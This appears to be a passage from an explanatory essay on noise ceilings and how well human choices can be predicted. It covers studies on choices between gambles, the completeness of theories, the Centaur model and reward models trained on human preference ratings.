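The *noise ceiling* is the best accuracy any predictor can reach, given how often people contradict their own earlier choices. Suppose people pick the option they favor 85% of the time, and they make the same comparisons in two separate sittings. Their answers agree if they pick their favorite both times (0.85 × 0.85) or neither time (0.15 × 0.15), for a total probability of 74.5%. A predictor that knew every favorite would be right 85% of the time, and no predictor that sees only the options can do better. A model with 75% accuracy is therefore ten points below the ceiling.

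In practice, we observe the agreement and have to work back to the ceiling. If people are equally consistent on every comparison and agree with themselves at a rate A, the ceiling is

(1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2,

which gives 85% when A is 74.5%. But suppose someone never wavers on 49% of comparisons and tosses a coin on the rest. The two sittings still agree 74.5% of the time, but now the ceiling is also 74.5%, and a model with that accuracy has nothing left to learn. In general, the ceiling lies somewhere between A and the value the formula gives.

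A third sitting doesn't distinguish these two people, because both give the same answer all three times on about 62% of comparisons. Over five sittings they differ, with the evenly inconsistent person giving the same answer every time on 44% of comparisons and the other person on 52%.

Other errors are harder to remove. The ceiling looks too high if people remember their earlier answers and repeat them, and too low if their tastes change between sittings. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) finds that common estimators for brain recordings are also too low, partly because people differ from one another. An estimate that is too low makes the gap we are looking for seem smaller than it is.

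The ceiling also depends on whether the predictor knows who is choosing. *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions* describes how to calculate ceilings within one person and between people. Suppose each person still picks their own favorite 85% of the time, but only 80% of people share the more popular favorite in each comparison. A predictor that doesn't know who is choosing can be right at most 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 71% of the time. An observer can predict the other 14 points only by studying the individual.

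### Rival explanations for a gap

If a model falls short of the ceiling, hardness is only one possible reason.

| Explanation | Example | What would shrink the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Missing features | A tenant cares about street noise, but the records list only size and rent | Recording more about the options |
| Too few data | The model has seen 50 of the tenant's choices and needs 500 | More comparisons |
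| Differences between people | One tenant wants a garden and another doesn't, but the model treats them as one person | Fitting each person separately |
| Hardness | A tenant follows a secret key | Nothing in an ordinary record of choices, though reports of the tenant's reasoning might help |

We can't establish hardness by ruling out the other explanations, because someone may still find a better learning method. A success is more conclusive, because if an efficient program learns to predict a person's choices up to the ceiling, those choices are learnable, at least for options from the same source.

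### Choices between gambles

Some of the best evidence comes from choices between gambles, such as 3 points for certain or an 80% chance of 4 points. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices for 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. They trained neural networks to predict what share of people would choose each gamble, then tested them on about 1,000 unseen pairs.

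They restricted some of the networks to the form of a classic theory. In expected utility theory, a person turns each payoff into a subjective value, multiplies it by its probability and adds up the results. Prospect theory also allows for people distorting the probabilities. The least restricted network could use all the information about both gambles in any way.

| Form of the network | Pairs on which it predicted the more popular gamble |
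|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | 82.3% |
| No restriction | 84.8% |

A rule that values each payoff separately therefore comes within 3.4 points of a network that can use any combination of features. A pseudorandom rule would leave all three at about 50%. More data also helped, as one would expect with a learnable rule. A quarter of the dataset was enough to learn a better utility curve than any that theorists had proposed, and the flexible networks overtook the classic theories once they had more data.

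Most of the remaining improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other, much as the diner's ranking predictably changes when frog's legs are on the menu. Peterson and colleagues then built a simpler model that reached 84.2%. It blends two utility curves and two ways of weighting probabilities, and the blend depends on features such as the largest and smallest payoffs.

Even a perfect theory would miss some pairs, because when people split almost evenly, chance determines which gamble is more popular in the sample. So the remaining 15% doesn't measure how far the network falls short of the best possible prediction. The network's accuracy is only a lower bound on how much is predictable.

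A prediction competition gives a better idea of how much remains. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, gave competitors data on 210 choice problems and asked them to predict people's choices in 60 new ones. The winning program predicted a new person's choices about as well as the average choice of 24 other people on the same problem did. Predicting from the average of 24 people adds about 1/24 of the variation between people to the unavoidable error, so the program's extra error was only about 4% of that variation.

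The competition also shows why the failure of one learning method proves little. Twenty teams submitted models, and the only one that used no psychological theory came 16th. The winner combined machine learning with a theory called BEAST, in which people weigh a gamble's average payoff against outcomes they imagine through partly biased mental sampling. In the completed study, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) report that a combination of this kind also predicts better than neural networks trained on much larger datasets. Anyone who had tried only the networks would have overestimated how much of people's behavior was unpredictable.

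### How much of the predictable variation theories capture

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, compare a theory with the best possible prediction from the same features. They define its *completeness* as

(error of a naive guess − error of the theory) / (error of a naive guess − error of the best possible rule).

A lookup table can be used to estimate the best possible rule. If many people have valued the same lottery, the table predicts that the next person will give the average of their values. In a study of 179 students who valued 50 lotteries, the naive guess was each lottery's average payoff, which had a mean squared error of 103.81. A version of prospect theory had an error of 67.38, and the table had an error of 65.58. The theory was therefore 95% complete, meaning that it achieved 95% of the table's reduction in error relative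 to the naive guess.

| What people did | Completeness of the best theory tested |
|---|---|
| Valued lotteries | 95% |
| Played a new game in which no move was plainly worse than another | 68% |
| Played a new game in which one move did much better than the rest against a random opponent | 97% |
| Made up sequences of coin flips | 24% |

The low score for coin flips doesn't indicate computational hardness, because counting is enough to find the patterns that economists' theories miss. The task was to predict the eighth flip in a person's sequence from the first seven. There are only 128 possible sequences of seven flips, so the lookup table needs only 128 rows.

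A lookup table works only if each option comes up many times, so this method can't detect hardness, which requires a vast number of options. The method does show that a theory may fail to capture behavior that is easy to predict. The same seems true of games. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) studied more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 games and found that a neural network predicted them better than the leading theories did.

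A theory can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything, as *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) points out. Economists therefore measure a theory's *restrictiveness*, which depends on how well the theory can fit artificial data, according to *Theory as data compression* (2026). *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a measure that lowers a theory's score if many of the settings it allows would predict badly. These corrections matter to someone who wants to state the rule people follow, but a flexible model is fine for prediction as long as it works on new choices.

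### Why group averages are not enough

Suppose a thousand diners each have their own secret digits. About half of them will order any given menu, because half of the possible answers are 5 or more. A model that always predicts 50% would do as well as a lookup table with a row for every menu, so we would conclude that the model captured everything predictable, even though each diner follows an exact rule.

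The results on gambles and lotteries are therefore compatible with rules that are hard to learn and differ from person to person. In the lottery study, most of the error remained even with the lookup table. Some of that error comes from inconsistent choices and some from differences between the students, but pooled data can't show how large each part is or whether the differences are easy to learn.

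Peterson and colleagues also adjusted their two-curve model to individual participants. Its mean squared error on each person's new choices was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best standard form of prospect theory. The improvement is small, and without an estimate of the lowest achievable error for each person, we can't say how much more improvement was possible.

### Are unpredictable choices random?

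In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden structure in choices that psychologists usually attribute to chance. They combined data from 1,392 people who played about 169,000 short games. In each game, a player sees four payouts and then chooses between two slot machines. Players get either one free choice or six. With six, it can be worth trying the machine that looks worse to learn about it.

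People's first free choices are more erratic in the longer games. The standard explanation is a three-parameter formula that compares the average payouts so far, adds a bonus for the less familiar machine and a preference for left or right, and treats the remaining variation as random. This is a weighted sum with Bradley–Terry noise, one of the easiest kinds of rule to learn. If a more complicated rule caused the extra variability, flexible neural networks might find it.

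| Predictor | Accuracy in one-choice games | Accuracy in six-choice games |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, same for everyone | 80.7% | 73.2% |
| Neural networks, average, not told who was playing | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Formula, fitted to each person | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Neural networks, average, told who was playing | 81.9% | 75.9% |

Without the player's identity as an input, the networks did no better than the formula. Adding it helped slightly, but the longer games remained about six points harder to predict. Adding information about earlier games did not close this gap, which was already present in people's first games.

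These results alone fit a hard rule as well as randomness. Repeated games help separate the two. In an earlier experiment that Luo and colleagues describe, Wang and colleagues gave people identical games more than once. Some of the variability repeated, but a substantial part did not, so no fixed rule based only on what the player saw could account for that part.

A rule could still depend on something that changed between the repeats, and Luo and colleagues mention where people look, how they fidget, and whether they are alert or bored. But deliberate randomness better fits the pattern within the longer games, where players became more predictable as they had fewer choices left and less to gain from experimenting. It would be strange for a hidden rule's effect to fade in the same way, though the data don't exclude it.

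### One model for many experiments

In the test covering the widest range of decisions so far, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text and used them to train a language model called Centaur. The experiments include more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. For participants not seen in training, Centaur assigned an average probability of about 64% to the responses they made, compared with 57% for specialized psychological models. (These are geometric averages calculated from the published scores of 0.44 and 0.56.) Centaur did better than the specialized models in all but one of the experiments for which such a model was available.

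Binz and colleagues could estimate a noise ceiling for only two datasets, including Peterson and colleagues' collection of gambles. Centaur exceeded both ceilings, which is possible because its input normally includes a participant's earlier responses, while standard ceilings are calculated on the assumption that each response depends only on the options. When Centaur predicted each response without that history, it did only as well as the specialized models, at roughly half of the estimated ceiling.

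So an efficient program can make up for the missing half if it sees the person's history. The history may show what this person likes, in which case differences between people caused the gap and a program can learn them. Or it may show habits, such as pressing the same key several times in a row, that help predict the next response but reveal nothing about the person's taste. In that case, an efficient program might still be unable to learn some of the rule.

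Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu raised a similar doubt in 2025, when they reported that Centaur still predicts well when it sees only a participant's past choices and no description of the task. Others doubt that it resembles a human mind at all. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test on which people manage about seven. The first criticism matters more for the question of hardness, because a model can predict people's choices without thinking like them. Researchers could settle it by showing participants new options in random order and giving models credit only for what they predict beyond such habits.

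In one case, Binz and colleagues identified a pattern that Centaur had learned and existing theories had missed. Participants chose between two products, each with a positive or negative rating from four experts of differing reliability. The researchers looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and a simpler model did not. In these, people seemed to combine two strategies, counting the positive ratings and trusting the most reliable expert. A formula that mixed the two strategies fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did.

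Both strategies are weighted sums. Counting gives the four experts weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1, and trusting the most reliable expert gives them 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. An equal mixture of the two is also a weighted sum, with weights of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and about 0.56, so the structure that earlier models had missed was of the easiest kind to learn.

### Ratings of chatbot answers

Chatbot developers train a *reward model*, a network that gives higher scores to answers people prefer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the people who rated their training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. By the earlier calculation, the accuracy ceiling for a model that doesn't know who is rating is between 72.6% and about 84%. Their reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters they had learned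 from and 69.6% of choices by new raters. If the comparisons used to measure agreement and accuracy were similar, the models were between zero and about 11 points below the ceiling for familiar raters.

This range is wide because agreement between people doesn't show how consistent each of them is. To measure that consistency, developers would have to show the same person the same pair of answers several times, and ordinary rating datasets don't include these repeats.

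Newer benchmarks for reward models often measure something other than taste. RewardBench 2 (Malik et al., 2025) mostly asks a model to pick the one good answer out of four, and reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the previous version. But many of its questions test whether an answer is correct or follows instructions, so a model may get a question wrong because it can't do the mathematics, even if people's preferences are easy to learn.

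In *WorldPM* (2025), Wang and colleagues trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million comparisons from public forums. With more data and larger models, performance improved on questions with objective answers and on spotting deceptively flawed answers, but it showed no such trend on subjective preferences. The lack of a trend is one of the signs of hardness, but it would also appear if the models were already performing as well as possible for a group of raters with differing preferences.

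The form of the reward model can also cause a gap. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three answers, where two-thirds of people prefer the first to the second, two-thirds the second to the third, and two-thirds the third to the first. A predictor that stores the majority preference for each pair is right 67% of the time. A model that gives each answer a single score must get at least one pair wrong, so its accuracy is at most 56%. The 11-point difference comes from using a single score, and a table with three entries would remove it.

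Dong and colleagues prove that describing the answers in more detail reduces one source of error, because the model can tell more answers apart, but can increase another by exposing more of these circular preferences. They tested this on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, and the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A reward model may therefore stop improving as its descriptions get more detailed, even if no rater follows a rule that is hard to infer.

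Another possible explanation is too little data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the number of comparisons a Bradley–Terry model needs depends on how lopsided the preferences are and how well the comparisons connect the options. If most pairs are nearly tied, or if the options fall into groups that people rarely compare with each other, even a large dataset can contain little information about the model's scores.

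Some of the most encouraging results on individual taste come from models with only a few adjustable numbers per person. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) assumes that everyone's reward function is a weighted sum of the same few basic reward functions. The method learns these basic functions from many users and can then estimate a new user's weights from only about ten choices. In a test, real users preferred its personalized answers to standard answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o 67% of the time.

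So part of what distinguishes one user from another is easy to learn. The 67% figure doesn't show how large that part is, because it measures how much people liked the new answers, not how many of their choices the weights predict. Someone could have a few broad tastes that ten choices reveal and many particular ones that those choices don't.

### Where a hard part could remain

Suppose a person follows an easy rule on 95% of comparisons and a secret rule on the other 5%. On that 5%, they pick their favorite 95% of the time. A model that learned the easy rule perfectly and guessed on the rest would fall 2.25 points below the ceiling. In the earlier example, the ceiling was still uncertain by ten points after two sittings, so a gap that small would be easy to miss.

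An observer could look for hard cases by giving each person the same comparisons five times and keeping only those they answered the same way every time. A good model should predict nearly all of these. If it were right only half the time on some recognizable group, such as choices between paintings, the observer could add features, collect more choices about paintings and ask the person to explain them. Computational hardness would become a serious explanation only if a model still failed with more features and more data.

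Most existing experiments are unlikely to contain such a group. In the study of 179 students, three numbers describe each lottery, and a rule based on three numbers is hard to learn only if it depends on their exact digits. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025) points out that most research has described gambles in numbers, while real decisions often depend on descriptions in words. Researchers also tend to choose tasks they can describe with a few features, which excludes many of the tastes that might be hard to learn.

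The participants are not representative either. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* reports that they come mostly from rich Western countries and that its data include little about how individuals differ. Centaur predicted people's choices in some unfamiliar settings, including a game with three slot machines instead of two and a set of logic problems, but these were short laboratory tasks with little at stake.

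Important decisions are often rare, unfamiliar or the result of long thought, and high average accuracy on everyday choices is weak evidence that a model can predict them. A model could be right about thousands of choices between films and fail to predict whether someone would move abroad to care for a parent. The noise ceiling is also hard to measure for such decisions. Someone who has spent a year deciding whether to move can't decide again without remembering their first answer, and by the time they have forgotten their reasons, their circumstances will probably have changed.
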